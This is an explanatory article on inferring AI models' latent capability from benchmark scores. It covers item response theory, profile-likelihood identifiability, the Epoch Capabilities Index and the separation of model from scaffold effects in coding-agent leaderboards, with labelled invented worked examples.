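# Identifying an AI model's latent capability from test results when elicitation and budget are limited

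## What a test score says about ability

Developers, government institutes and independent research groups test AI language models by giving them questions or tasks and counting how many the models solve. Testers usually want to predict how a model will do on other work, or to judge whether it is close to a dangerous capability. For either purpose they need an estimate of the model's ability, or latent capability, which nobody observes directly and which they infer from test results using a statistical model. The tools for this inference come mostly from educational testing. Many of the tools for checking whether it can succeed come from systems biology, where researchers fit equations to cells they can only partly measure.

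A model that fails a programming task may lack the ability. It may also have the ability but fail because the testers wrote a confusing prompt or left out a tool the task needs. Or it may have been halfway to a solution when it reached the testers' limit on tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. The score is zero in every case, but someone deciding whether to release the model should care about the cause, because a user can write a better prompt or pay for more tokens the next day.

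Elicitation means drawing out a model's ability. An elicitation setting is everything the testers choose about how the model works during the test: the prompt, the tools, the reasoning effort, any fine-tuning, and the scaffold (the software that gives the model tools, instructions and a loop of actions).

### From answers to ability

Item response theory (IRT) is a family of models that predict success on an item, meaning one test question or task, from the ability of whoever attempts it and from properties of the item. Its simplest member is the Rasch model. As Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, sets it out, success depends only on the gap between ability θ and the item's difficulty b:

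P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

Ability and difficulty are both measured in logits. A logit is the logarithm of the odds of success, so a gap of 0 between ability and difficulty means a 50% chance. For example, if ability is 1.5 and difficulty is 0.5, the gap is 1 and the probability of success is 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 73%.

The two-parameter model adds a discrimination a, which sets how steeply success rises around the item's difficulty:

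P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

If the same item had a discrimination of 2, the same model would solve it 88% of the time.

Under the Rasch model, the number of items solved contains all the information about ability that the answers provide, so it doesn't matter which items were solved. The two-parameter model weights each solved item by its discrimination, so two AI models with equal scores can have different estimated abilities.

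Both models usually include an assumption of local independence, which means that for an AI model of given ability, success on one item does not change the odds of success on another. Stanford AIMS Lab warns that items sharing a passage or a prompt template can violate this assumption. Twenty tasks set in one code repository may therefore provide much less evidence than twenty independent tasks.

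AI models are easier to measure than students in one respect. A student remembers a question, but a model can attempt the same item many times with no memory between attempts, so a tester can estimate its success probability directly. Repeated attempts use tokens, however, and even a very precise success rate on one item doesn't show how well the model does on others.

### Which ability?

In statistics, an estimand is the exact quantity someone is trying to estimate. For AI models, "ability" can refer to at least three different estimands.

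In the narrowest sense, ability means performance under one named setting. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) defines ability as performance within a "specified benchmark domain and evaluation protocol", not as a general measure of intelligence. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026), an item response theory (IRT) analysis of planning tests, treats each pairing of a model with a test condition as a separate test-taker, so one model tested under two conditions has two abilities.

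A tester may instead want ability averaged over settings. In an invented example, a model has an ability of 0 logits with a bare prompt, 1 with tools, and 3 with tools and a purpose-built scaffold. The plain average is 1.3. If the tester expects 80% of users to type bare prompts and the rest to split evenly between the other two settings, the weighted average is 0.4. Neither average is wrong, but the tester has to choose the weights by judging how people will use the model, because the test data cannot supply them.

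Ability can also mean performance under the best setting that could be found. In the example this is at least 3, since someone might still build a better scaffold. No finite search covers every prompt, so the settings already tried give only a lower bound. But the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high, so a careful tester will rerun the winning setting on fresh items before reporting its score.

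A company choosing a model for its help desk wants the first of these, measured in the setting it will deploy. A regulator worried about misuse should want the last, because a determined attacker will look for it. On an item of difficulty 1, the invented model succeeds 27% of the time with the bare prompt and 88% with the scaffold, so the choice of estimand can easily matter more than any statistical error.

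Testers work with two budgets. The token budget is the number of tokens allowed in one attempt at one item. The evaluation budget is the total amount testers can spend on all runs and on building elicitation settings. If an evaluation budget covers 100 million tokens of runs, it allows 100 attempts with a token budget of 1 million, or 1,000 attempts with a token budget of 100,000 (these figures are also invented). The token budget is part of the setting and therefore part of the estimand. Ability at 100,000 tokens and ability at 1 million are different quantities, and success may keep rising as the token budget grows. The evaluation budget mostly limits precision, but it also affects the best-setting estimand itself, because the best setting testers could find depends on how much they spent searching.

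### What results can and cannot fix

Even after a tester has chosen an estimand, more testing may not determine it. We can model the log-odds of success as θ + e − b, where θ is the model's ability, e is the effect of the elicitation setting, and b is the item's difficulty. Suppose a model solves 10 of 20 items of difficulty 0, all under one scaffold. This result is equally consistent with an ability of 0 and a neutral scaffold, an ability of 3 and a scaffold that lowers the log-odds by 3, or an ability of −3 and a scaffold that raises them by 3. Testing ten thousand more items under the same scaffold would not distinguish between these possibilities.

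This is a failure of structural identifiability, meaning that even unlimited data of this kind would not determine θ. Raue, Kreutz and colleagues point out in *Structural and practical identifiability analysis of partially observed dynamical models* that refining the existing measurements cannot solve this problem and that only a qualitatively new measurement can. Here that might be runs in another setting whose effect the testers already know. The testers can also change the question by setting e to 0 for this scaffold, so that θ means ability with this scaffold, which the data do determine.

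The Rasch model has a milder ambiguity of the same sort. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Learning* explains that adding the same constant to every ability and every difficulty leaves all predicted probabilities unchanged. Analysts remove the ambiguity by convention, for instance by setting the average ability to 0.

A parameter is practically identifiable when the data testers actually have confine it to a finite, useful interval. Wang and Hao (2026), in *Parameter Identifiability beyond the Fisher Information Approximation in Data-Driven Modeling*, define practical identifiability by a confidence interval bounded in both directions at a stated confidence level. Wieland, Hauber and colleagues (2021), in *On structural and practical identifiability*, note that more measurements of the same kind can fix a practical failure but not a structural one. A finite interval can still be too wide to be useful.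 For example, an ability interval from −2 to 9 logits covers models that solve an item of difficulty 0 anywhere from 12% of the time to practically always.

### The profile likelihood

An analyst can use the profile likelihood to find which values of one parameter are compatible with the data when the statistical model contains other parameters. These others are called nuisance parameters if the analyst must allow for them but has no interest in them for their own sake. When estimating ability, the effect of a scaffold is a typical nuisance parameter.

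1. Fit the whole model and record the highest log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the fitted model assigns to the observed answers.
2. Fix ability at some value and refit everything else, so that the nuisance parameters do their best to make up for it.
3. Repeat over a range of abilities, and plot twice the fall in log-likelihood from its maximum. This curve is the loss of fit.
4. Keep every ability at which the loss is no more than 3.84. Those values form an approximate 95% confidence interval.

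In large samples, the loss at the true value approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, and 3.84 is the 95th percentile of that distribution. *Functional and parametric identifiability for universal differential equations* (Loman and Baker, 2025) uses a cutoff of 1.92 on the log-likelihood, which is the same rule without doubling the log-likelihood.

The refitting in step 2 is easy to skip, but skipping it can lead to a wrong conclusion. In the example with one scaffold, an analyst who raises ability to 3 while holding the scaffold effect at 0 will see the fit get much worse, and may conclude that the data rule out an ability of 3. If the analyst refits the scaffold effect, it drops to −3 and the fit is as good as before.

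The resulting curve takes one of three shapes. A flat curve indicates a structural problem, and its interval runs from minus infinity to infinity. A curve that rises past 3.84 on one side but levels off below it on the other gives only a lower or an upper bound. A curve that crosses 3.84 on both sides gives a finite interval, with the crossings as its ends. A single failure on an item of difficulty 0, with the difficulty known and no scaffold effect, gives only an upper bound, since any ability below about 1.8 logits is consistent with the result. The failed programming task alone provides roughly this much information, even before we consider the prompt or the tokens.

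Raue and his colleagues introduced this use of the method in 2009. They credit the profile itself to statistical work from 1988 and 2000, and their contribution was to detect non-identifiability from its shape. They tested the method on a model of a cell signalling pathway with seven unknown parameters. Four had flat profiles because all concentrations were measured in arbitrary units, so the data did not fix the absolute scale. A fifth, the rate at which a protein enters the nucleus, had a lower bound but no upper one. They then added two hypothetical measurements, one of them an absolute concentration, and recalculated. The four parameters with flat profiles became structurally identifiable, and the nuclear import rate gained an upper bound.

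Chalmers, Pek and Liu introduced the same kind of interval for educational tests in *Profile-likelihood Confidence Intervals in Item Response Theory Models* (2017).

### Twenty items, all solved

Suppose a model solves all 20 items of a test, and every item has a known difficulty of 0. (This example is invented too.) With the difficulties known and the setting named, there is nothing to refit. The probability of a perfect score is P multiplied by itself 20 times, and the loss of fit at ability θ comes to

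40 × ln(1 + exp(−θ))

This shrinks towards 0 as θ grows without ever reaching it, so no finite ability fits best. Setting it equal to 3.84 gives ln(1 + exp(−θ)) = 0.096, so exp(−θ) = 0.101 and θ = 2.3. The interval therefore runs from about 2.3 logits to infinity. At the lower end, the model would solve such an item 91% of the time.

Adding more items of the same kind helps only a little if the model solves them all. If it solved 200 out of 200, the lower bound would rise to about 4.6, but the upper end would still be infinite. A single miss makes the upper end finite: with 19 solved out of 20, the interval is roughly 1.4 to 5.8. Testers who want an upper bound therefore need failures, which they can get with fewer items by setting harder ones.

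The perfect score meets Wang and Hao's condition for practical non-identifiability, an interval unbounded in at least one direction, but not Raue and colleagues' stricter definition, which requires a unique best fit. The problem is also practical in the ordinary sense, because a model of finite ability would eventually fail an item of difficulty 0 if the testers kept giving it such items.

The cut-off of 3.84 is a poor approximation here. The chi-squared rule assumes that the best estimate lies inside the range of possible values and that the log-likelihood is roughly parabolic around it, and a perfect score meets neither condition. A model whose true ability is 2.2 logits gets a perfect score about 12% of the time, and each time the rule produces an interval that starts at 2.3 and excludes the true value. For this model, the nominal 95% interval is therefore wrong at least 12% of the time.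 A tester who wants a safer lower bound can use 1.8 logits, the ability at which a perfect score has a 5% chance.

Software may well return a finite ability estimate for a perfect score, even though no finite best value exists. Johnson's *profileci*, a function for computing confidence intervals, searches for the best estimate between −5 and 5 by default, so a perfect score would push the search to the edge of that range. The documentation warns of problems when there is no finite best value.

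A more common remedy is a prior, an assumption about which abilities are plausible before the test. Stanford AIMS Lab recommends it for perfect scores because it gives finite, sensible values. In this example, however, the upper end of the interval then comes from the assumption. With a bell-shaped prior centred on 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the best estimate is 2.1 and the profile interval ends at 3.4. Doubling the standard deviation, with the same 20 correct answers, moves the estimate to 3.2 and the upper end to 5.6. Wieland and colleagues object more generally that informative priors mask non-identifiability, and they would allow only priors based on real prior knowledge. Such knowledge is hard to get for a new AI model, which may be far more capable than anything its testers have seen.

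### Fisher information and where it misleads

Computing a profile likelihood requires refitting the statistical model many times. The traditional shortcut uses Fisher information, which measures how much a test result is expected to narrow a parameter's estimate. In the two-parameter model, when an item's difficulty and discrimination are known, its information about ability is a²P(1 − P), where a is the discrimination and P is the probability of a correct answer. AIMS Foundations' *Source code for torch_measure.cat.fisher* (2026) implements this formula for choosing test items. In the Rasch model, a is 1, so the formula reduces to P(1 − P).

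P(1 − P) equals 1/4 − (P − 1/2)². The squared term is never negative, so the maximum is 0.25, reached when the model has a 50% chance of success. An item that the model solves 90% of the time gives 0.09, and one that it solves 99% of the time gives about 0.01.

Information adds up over independent items, and *What is Information?* (Wright, 1990) gives the sum as 1 divided by the square of the standard error. Twenty items that the model has a 50% chance of solving give a sum of 5 and a standard error of 0.45 logits. Reaching the same precision with items the model solves 99% of the time would take about 500 items. Criteria for choosing among many items at once start from this sum.

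The analyst turns information into an interval by going 1.96 standard errors either side of the best estimate. This in effect replaces the true loss-of-fit curve with a parabola. The table compares the two methods on the invented test of 20 items, all of difficulty 0.

| Items solved | Best estimate | 95% interval from the profile | 95% interval from Fisher information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 20 | 0 | −0.89 to 0.89 | −0.88 to 0.88 |
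| 19 of 20 | 2.9 | 1.4 to 5.8 | 0.9 to 5.0 |
| 20 of 20 | infinite | 2.3 to infinity | none |

The Fisher interval works well in the middle of the scale. Near the top, the likelihood curve is lopsided, and both ends of the symmetric Fisher interval are too low. A perfect score has no finite ability estimate, so a program that stops its search at some large value gives a meaningless interval. If it stops at 10 logits, the interval runs from about −55 to 75, which hides the one solid finding, that ability is above roughly 2. Wieland and colleagues show the same problem with a parameter from synthetic biology. The Fisher interval was so wide that it wrongly suggested a structural problem, although the profile likelihood bounded the parameter on one side.

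The opposite mistake, reporting a finite interval when the data give no upper limit, is probably more dangerous because it looks like success. Raue and colleagues computed two intervals for the nuclear import rate in the signalling pathway. The one based on the curvature at the best fit ended at 0.15 (on a logarithmic scale), while the one based on the profile likelihood had no upper limit. The curvature method approximates the profile with a parabola, which always crosses the cut-off eventually, even when the actual profile levels off below it.

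On ordinary ability tests, the accuracy of confidence intervals based on a normal approximation depends on the set-up. *Optimal and Most Exact Confidence Intervals for Person Parameters* (Doebler, Doebler and Holling, 2012) reports that on short and medium tests these intervals often cover the true ability less frequently than they should. *Faster Confidence Intervals for Item Response Theory via an Approximate Likelihood Profile* (Paaßen, Göpfert and Pinkwart) reports the reverse for simulated tests of 10 or 20 items. Normal-approximation intervals meant to cover the true ability 95% of the time were too wide and covered it 98 to 100% of the time, while profile intervals covered it 92 to 95% of the time. These simulations used a prior on ability and difficulty, which guarantees that both ends of the interval are finite, so they don't show how the intervals behave for perfect scores when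 there is no prior.

A profile is therefore worth computing when a test is short, when a model solves nearly everything or nearly nothing, or when a nuisance parameter such as a scaffold effect can trade off against ability. Computing time is rarely a good reason to skip it. In the simulations by Paaßen and colleagues, a direct profile took about 37 milliseconds per student, compared with 0.3 milliseconds for the shortcut.

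## The Epoch Capabilities Index: a scale whose zero and unit are chosen

The worked examples so far used items of known difficulty. Published results for AI models don't include difficulties, and they are incomplete because developers report different benchmarks and few people still run the older ones on new models. To put all these models on one scale, an analyst has to estimate the difficulties and the abilities together from the same scores.

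*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) does this for 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Three of its five authors work at Epoch AI, a research organisation that uses the method for its public Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

### Joining the benchmarks

Ho and colleagues assume that

score = sigmoid(slope × (capability − difficulty))

where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). This is the two-parameter IRT model with a whole benchmark in place of an item. Capability is their word for ability, and the slope plays the part of discrimination.

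Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the 6,802 possible pairs of model and benchmark. Models tested on several benchmarks make a common scale possible, since their scores show how much harder one benchmark is than another, so they left out every model with three or fewer scores. If two groups of benchmarks had no models in common, each group would have its own zero and unit, and nobody could compare models across the groups. Having too few scores that connect the groups is nearly as bad. The developer Anthropic runs its own version of the index with hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. According to *Epoch AI*, a page of third-party notes, so few data connect the internal and public benchmarks that this version's scores aren't comparable with the public ones.

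The fit has 255 parameters: 179 abilities, 38 difficulties and 38 slopes. Two are set by convention, which leaves 253 to estimate from the data, with about five scores per parameter.

Ho and colleagues choose the values that minimise the squared differences between predicted and actual scores. Each benchmark average counts as one observation, so MMLU, a general knowledge test with roughly 16,000 questions, has no more weight than a much smaller benchmark. They point out that splitting a benchmark in two would therefore double its influence without adding any data.

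### Shift and scale

GPT-5 at high reasoning effort has an estimated capability of 2.65. On an invented benchmark with difficulty 2 and slope 1, the gap between capability and difficulty is 0.65 and the predicted score is 66%. Multiplying the capability and the difficulty by 20, adding 100 to both, and dividing the slope by 20 gives a capability of 153, a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.05. The gap is now 13, but 13 times 0.05 is again 0.65, so the predicted score is still 66%.

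This example combines two structural ambiguities:

1. **Shift.** Adding the same constant to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the gaps unchanged. The Rasch model has this ambiguity too.
2. **Scale.** Multiplying every capability and difficulty by some factor, and dividing every slope by it, leaves slope × gap unchanged. The Rasch model escapes this one because its slope is always 1.

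The factor can even be negative, which reverses the ranking and makes every slope negative without changing the predictions. Without a convention for the zero and unit, the profile likelihood for GPT-5's ability is flat, because an analyst can fix that ability at 2.65 or at 153, refit the other parameters, and get an equally good fit.

Ho and colleagues remove both ambiguities with one benchmark, WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning. They fix its slope at 1, which sets the scale's unit and direction, and then shift the finished estimates so that WinoGrande's difficulty is 0.

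Ho and colleagues also use regularisation, a penalty on large parameter values, with a strength of 0.1. Among solutions that fit the data equally well, the penalty favours those with smaller values. For the three numbers in the example, the squares add up to about 12 in the first version and about 43,000 in the second. The penalty also keeps estimates finite when a benchmark's scores are nearly all close to 0 or 100%, much as a prior does for a perfect score. However, it means that the choice of anchor can affect the fit, because what counts as a large value depends on the zero and the unit. This effect seems small in practice, since the estimates changed very little when Ho and colleagues swapped WinoGrande for other anchors.

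Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that the current version of the public index is a Bayesian fit, which produces many plausible sets of parameter values instead of a single best one. Within each set, the difficulties add up to 0 and the slopes have a geometric mean of 1. Epoch then stretches and shifts each set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, which fixes both the zero and the unit of the scale.

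### What the anchor can and cannot change

A rough version of this conversion is possible with the 2025 estimates. These are 1.81 for the June 2024 release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 2.65 for GPT-5, so one unit becomes 20 / 0.84, or about 24 points. The last column of the table gives the values Epoch AI later published from a newer fit.

| Model | 2025 estimate | Converted | Published ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
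| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.81 | 130 | 130 |
| o1-mini | 2.16 | 138.3 | 136.6 |
| o1 | 2.28 | 141.2 | 142.7 |
| o3 | 2.51 | 146.7 | 147.1 |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 150 | 150 |

The order of the models, their predicted scores and the ratios of the gaps between them are the same on any such scale. For example, o1 sits 56% of the way from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 both on the 2025 scale and after the conversion. Ho and colleagues suggest reading the scale this way, in units of the jump between two models that people have used.

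Ratios of ECI scores are meaningless because they depend on where the scale's zero is set. GPT-5 scores 46% higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the 2025 scale but 15% higher on the public one. Epoch AI itself says that absolute ECI values are meaningless on their own.

A change in the speed of progress is a ratio of gaps, so it doesn't depend on the choice of zero and unit either. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts the acceleration of April 2024 at 90%. That estimate could still be wrong for other reasons. When Ho and colleagues tested their method for detecting accelerations on simulated data that contained none, it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average.

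The choice of reference models changes the error bars. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no uncertainty in the public index because Epoch fixes them at 130 and 150 in every plausible set of values. The interval for any other model describes its position relative to those two. The published 90% interval for o1 is 140.9 to 143.7, and different reference models would change both its width and its location.

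Epoch also says that the scale is linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. That claim depends on the sigmoid. Suppose three models score 50%, 73% and 88% on a benchmark. With a sigmoid of slope 1, their abilities are equally spaced, at 0, 1 and 2 above the benchmark's difficulty. If scores rose linearly with ability, the second gap would be about two-thirds of the first. A forum essay, *General capability*, criticises the index on these grounds and compares it to IQ, where modelling assumptions also determine the size of the intervals.

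I think the criticism is right, and Ho and colleagues' own results support it.

They also tried a straight line that stops at 0 and 100%. In cross-validation, which tests a fit on scores held back from it, the line did about as well as the sigmoid (R² of 0.868 against 0.864). The scores therefore give little reason to prefer either curve, although the two can put different distances between the same models.

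### The setting inside the number

Fixing the zero and the unit doesn't correct for differences in elicitation. Epoch AI ran some of the 2025 benchmarks itself with a consistent set-up, but took many scores from outside sources, which generally don't use the same scaffold for every model. It entered different reasoning settings as separate models, such as "GPT-5-high" and "Claude Opus 4 (16K thinking)". Each of the 179 capability estimates therefore describes a model at a particular setting, and the scores can't be used to determine how much of the estimate is due to that setting.

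Evaluation settings can have a large effect. Anthropic reported that the October 2024 release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 65% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Epoch AI got an average of 55% over 16 runs and attributed the difference to evaluation settings. The two scores are 0.42 logits apart. That equals 2 ECI points on a benchmark with a slope of 0.21, Epoch's figure for the puzzle test ARC-AGI, and 5 points on one with a slope of 0.08, its figure for the machine-learning test WeirdML. The best score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so 5 points is about four months of progress. A single unusual score among many would move a model's ECI by less than this, but the effect of a setting that raises scores on every benchmark would not average out.

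Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and reports values for 264 models, with one entry per model. For each benchmark, Epoch now takes a model's highest score across reasoning efforts and inference providers, "to capture the upper end of each model's capabilities". This shifts the estimand from ability under a named setting towards ability under the best setting tried. The shift is incomplete because the best setting can differ between benchmarks, in which case no single setting achieves the combined result. The highest of several noisy scores is also biased upwards, probably most for the models that people test most often.

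The size of the unit may have changed. At launch, the upper reference point was GPT-5 at medium effort, according to a comment under Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. It is now GPT-5's best score across settings. If higher effort helps GPT-5, the same 20 points now cover a larger gap in ability.

*A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), a rebuild of the index by outsiders at the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, instead treats each effort setting as a separate test-taker. Each ability estimate then describes a model at one effort setting, but only 6% of the table of test-takers and benchmarks is filled, and the average test-taker has about six scores. The rebuild also adds human test-takers and replaces the single ability with four. Most humans score almost perfectly on abstract puzzles and near chance on questions like those in GPQA, while many models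 do the opposite, and a single index cannot produce both orderings.

### Error bars and robustness

Ho and colleagues calculated error bars for the 2025 estimates by moving one model's capability away from its best-fit value until the loss, the total error of the fit, had risen by 5%. This resembles a profile interval but differs from it in two ways.

They describe moving one value but don't mention refitting the others, which a profile requires. Without refitting, the interval is too narrow, especially for a new model whose scores come mostly from new benchmarks with uncertain difficulties. Epoch reports that capability, difficulty and slope are strongly correlated in the current fit, so changes in the others can partly offset a change in one.

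The 5% cut-off has the opposite effect. If we ignore the penalty and assume independent, normally distributed errors of equal size, the loss of fit is the number of scores times the logarithm of the ratio of squared errors. For a 5% rise in error, that is 1,324 × ln(1.05), or about 65, whereas a 95% interval would stop at 3.84, when the error had risen by only 0.3%. On a parabolic curve, the 5% rule therefore makes the bars about four times too wide. Adding scores for unrelated models also widens every existing bar, because the 5% is taken from a larger total error. The bars are useful for seeing which estimates are less certain than others, but they have no stated probability of containing the true value.

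The robustness checks are more reassuring, at least about the trend:

- Ho and colleagues dropped random subsets of benchmarks 100 times. The median rate of progress at the frontier was 0.54 units a year, against 0.55 in the main analysis, and 95% of the rates lay between 0.43 and 0.64.
- Requiring less overlap between benchmarks gave similar estimates, with more outliers.
- Models came out 0.12 units higher on benchmarks whose results developers publicise than on other benchmarks. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced differences as large, so this is weak evidence of developers optimising for the test.
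- Including the sparse data from before 2023 lowered the rate of progress to 0.42 units a year, which is the largest change of the four.

None of these checks varies the prompt, the scaffold or the reasoning effort, so none would detect a choice of settings that favours one developer's models on most benchmarks.

### FrontierCS: an effect for every run

In *FrontierCS 2*, Mang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) adapt Epoch's index to a benchmark of 48 research tasks. For nearly all the tasks, they take the code that accompanies a computer science paper, delete the paper's contribution, and ask an agent to write a replacement that beats the original. They test 12 models, each in one harness (their word for a scaffold), with one run per task. They use a thirteenth model, Kimi K2.7, only to set the scale's zero point.

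The FrontierCS Capabilities Index (FCI) needs only one reference model. Every slope in the pass-or-fail part of the fit is 1, as in the Rasch model, so only the shift is undetermined. Ten points equal one logit by definition.

The new element is a run effect u, which raises or lowers the agent's strength for the whole of one run. The probability that a run beats the original code on a given metric, such as speed or memory use, is

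P = sigmoid(strength + u − difficulty)

The same u also affects how far the run's final score lies above or below the original's. Without u, the fit would have the local independence problem again, treating several metrics from one run as independent evidence even though a single good or bad idea can determine all of them. Mang and colleagues assume that u follows a normal distribution around 0, average over that distribution, and estimate only its standard deviation rather than a separate u for each of the 624 runs.

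That standard deviation is 2.04 logits, or about 20 FCI points. On a metric where an agent would succeed half the time in an average run, it succeeds 88% of the time in a run one standard deviation above average and 12% of the time in a run one standard deviation below. Claude Opus 5.5 ranks first on the index, but the 90% intervals separate only agents whose scores are far apart. Mang and colleagues compute these intervals by resampling the tasks 500 times. They keep the run effect's standard deviation fixed, so the intervals leave out the uncertainty about it.

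The run effect, u, does not correct for elicitation. Each agent attempted each task only once, so u mixes luck with how well the agent suits the task, and only repeated runs could separate the two. The strength estimate still includes the effects of the harness, as Mang and colleagues acknowledge, and of reasoning effort, which was "max" for Claude Opus 5.5 and "high" for Gemini 4 Argon. Separating a model's contribution from its harness's would require running the same model in a second harness.

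## Coding agents: separating the model from its scaffold

A coding agent is a language model in a scaffold that lets it read files, edit them and run commands. Many teams send results for coding agents to public leaderboards, and some of them use the same models in different scaffolds. The leaderboards therefore contain what FrontierCS lacks, the same model in more than one scaffold. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, use this overlap to split an agent's ability into two parts:

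P(success) = sigmoid(model ability + scaffold ability − task difficulty)

Scaffold ability is the elicitation effect e from the earlier one-scaffold example, with a separate value for each scaffold. Because the terms are added, replacing a scaffold with one that is 1 logit better raises the log-odds of success by 1 for every model and task. The formula has no term for reasoning effort or token budget, so the estimates of the other terms include any effect they have.

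As in that example, testing one model in one scaffold determines only the sum of the model's and the scaffold's abilities. The profile likelihood of each ability stays flat no matter how many tasks the testers add.

### Adding a third run

In an invented example, all tasks have difficulty 0. Model A solves 60% of them in scaffold 1, and model B solves 50% in scaffold 2. A's lead of ln(0.6 / 0.4), or 0.41 logits, could come from the model, the scaffold or both, so B could be the better model even though a leaderboard would rank A first.

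The testers then run A in scaffold 2, where it solves 40%, which is −0.41 in log-odds. They can now make two comparisons that each change only one thing:

- **Same model, different scaffolds.** A's log-odds are 0.405 in scaffold 1 and −0.405 in scaffold 2, so scaffold 1 is 0.81 logits better.
- **Same scaffold, different models.** In scaffold 2, B's log-odds are 0 and A's are −0.405, so B is 0.41 logits better.

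The ranking has reversed. B is the stronger model, and A came first only because it had the better scaffold.

| | Scaffold 1 | Scaffold 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 40% |
| Model B | 69% (predicted) | 50% |

The additive formula also predicts that B in scaffold 1, the one pair the testers haven't run, will have log-odds of 0 + 0.81, or a success rate of about 69%. This fourth run would be the first test of the formula, because the formula can fit any three results perfectly.

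All of these figures have sampling error. With 100 tasks per run, the 95% interval is 0.2 to 1.4 logits for the scaffold difference and −0.2 to 1.0 for B's lead over A. The testers could be fairly confident that scaffold 1 is better, but they would need about 200 tasks per run to exclude 0 from the interval for B's lead. Testing additivity takes even more data. With 100 tasks in each of the four runs, the testers could not reject additivity if B solved anywhere from about 50% to 83% of tasks in scaffold 1. With 1,000 tasks per run, that range narrows to 64% to 74%.

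### Which pairs to run

Whether a larger set of results can separate models from scaffolds depends on which pairs testers have run. The pairs can be drawn as a graph, with a point for every model and every scaffold and a line between each model and scaffold that have been run together. The design is connected if the lines link all the points, directly or through other points. If the design is connected and all pairs attempt the same tasks, the additive formula determines every difference between models and every difference between scaffolds. As on the Epoch index, the zero still needs a convention, such as setting the average scaffold ability to 0.

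With M models and S scaffolds, a connected design needs at least M + S − 1 pairs, or three for the two models and two scaffolds in the example. Each extra pair provides one check on additivity, so a fully crossed design, which runs every model in every scaffold, provides (M − 1)(S − 1) checks. Ge and colleagues rank 74 models and 72 scaffolds, which requires at least 145 of the 5,328 possible pairs. They put the cost of an average run on the benchmark SWE-bench Verified at $350 to $500, so running every pair would cost $1.9 million to $2.7 million.

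The choice of pairs also affects precision. With 100 tasks per run and success rates near 50%, the log-odds from one run have a standard error of 0.2. Comparing two models in the same scaffold uses two runs, and the difference has a standard error of 0.28. If the two models share no scaffold and are linked only through a third model, the comparison uses four runs and the standard error rises to 0.4. A longer chain also relies on additivity at more points. Running every model in one scaffold keeps the chains short, and Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, did this with a scaffold called Terminus 2.

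A benchmark that uses a single scaffold throughout allows a fair comparison of models in that scaffold. It doesn't show how they would rank in another one, and its results can't separate the scaffold's ability from the difficulty of the tasks. Adding 1 to both the scaffold's ability and every task's difficulty changes no prediction. A second benchmark that tests the same scaffold alongside others can resolve this, but only if the scaffold's advantage over the others is the same on both benchmarks. For example, if that advantage is estimated on bug-fixing tasks, which suit the scaffold, and the scaffold is poor at making programs faster, a set of speed-up tasks will look harder than they are.

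When links are missing, a prior can still produce separate estimates for models and scaffolds. Suppose the testers have only the first two runs from the example, A in scaffold 1 and B in scaffold 2, and give every model and scaffold a bell-shaped prior centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Even with unlimited tasks, the best estimate is 0.2 for A (half of its sum of 0.41) and 0 for B, which wrongly ranks A above B. The 95% interval for A's lead runs from about −1.8 to 2.2, and more tasks for the same two pairs would not narrow it. The prior alone determines how each sum is split between model and scaffold. If the testers doubled the standard deviation for models only, four-fifths of A's sum would go to the model instead of half.

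Ge and colleagues use priors too, and 46 of their 72 scaffolds occur only once. They warn that they therefore can't accurately calibrate many scaffold abilities, and report that scaffolds seen once with a strong model tend to get high values. A prior would produce this pattern by attributing some of the model's ability to the scaffold. Other scaffold estimates have better support, such as the surprisingly low −0.71 for Anthropic's Claude Code. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, Claude Opus 4.5 does worse in Claude Code than in at least four other scaffolds.

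### How well the sum predicts

Ge and colleagues use four benchmarks:

- **SWE-bench Verified** has real bug reports and other issues from Python projects on the code-hosting site GitHub.
- **SWE-bench Pro** has a similar format but harder tasks and a wider variety of projects.
- **Terminal-Bench 2.0** has tasks in a computer terminal. Agents attempt each task several times, and Ge and colleagues count it as solved if at least half of the attempts succeed.
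- **GSO** asks agents to make programs faster, reaching at least 95% of the speed of an expert's version while still passing the correctness tests.

SWE-bench Pro and GSO each use the same scaffold for every model. In a joint fit to all four benchmarks, the average task difficulty is −0.87 for SWE-bench Verified, 0.41 for SWE-bench Pro and 2.91 for GSO. The comparison depends on scaffolds working equally well on every benchmark. It also leaves out tasks that no agent solved, which probably makes the hardest benchmarks look easier than they are.

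To test the formula, Ge and colleagues hide some of the results and predict them from the rest. They measure success by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen successful run has a higher predicted chance of success than a randomly chosen failed run. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

One test holds out random results and compares the additive formula with an ordinary Rasch model, which gives each agent a single ability. Another holds out all results for some agents whose model and scaffold each appear in other agents. The baseline in this second test ignores the agent and predicts each task's average success rate.

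| Benchmark | Hidden results: additive formula | Change from one ability per agent | New pairs: additive formula | New pairs: baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.939 | −0.001 | 0.930 | 0.852 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.925 | 0.000 | 0.923 | 0.839 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 0.870 | −0.005 | n/a | n/a |
| GSO | 0.810 | −0.004 | n/a | n/a |

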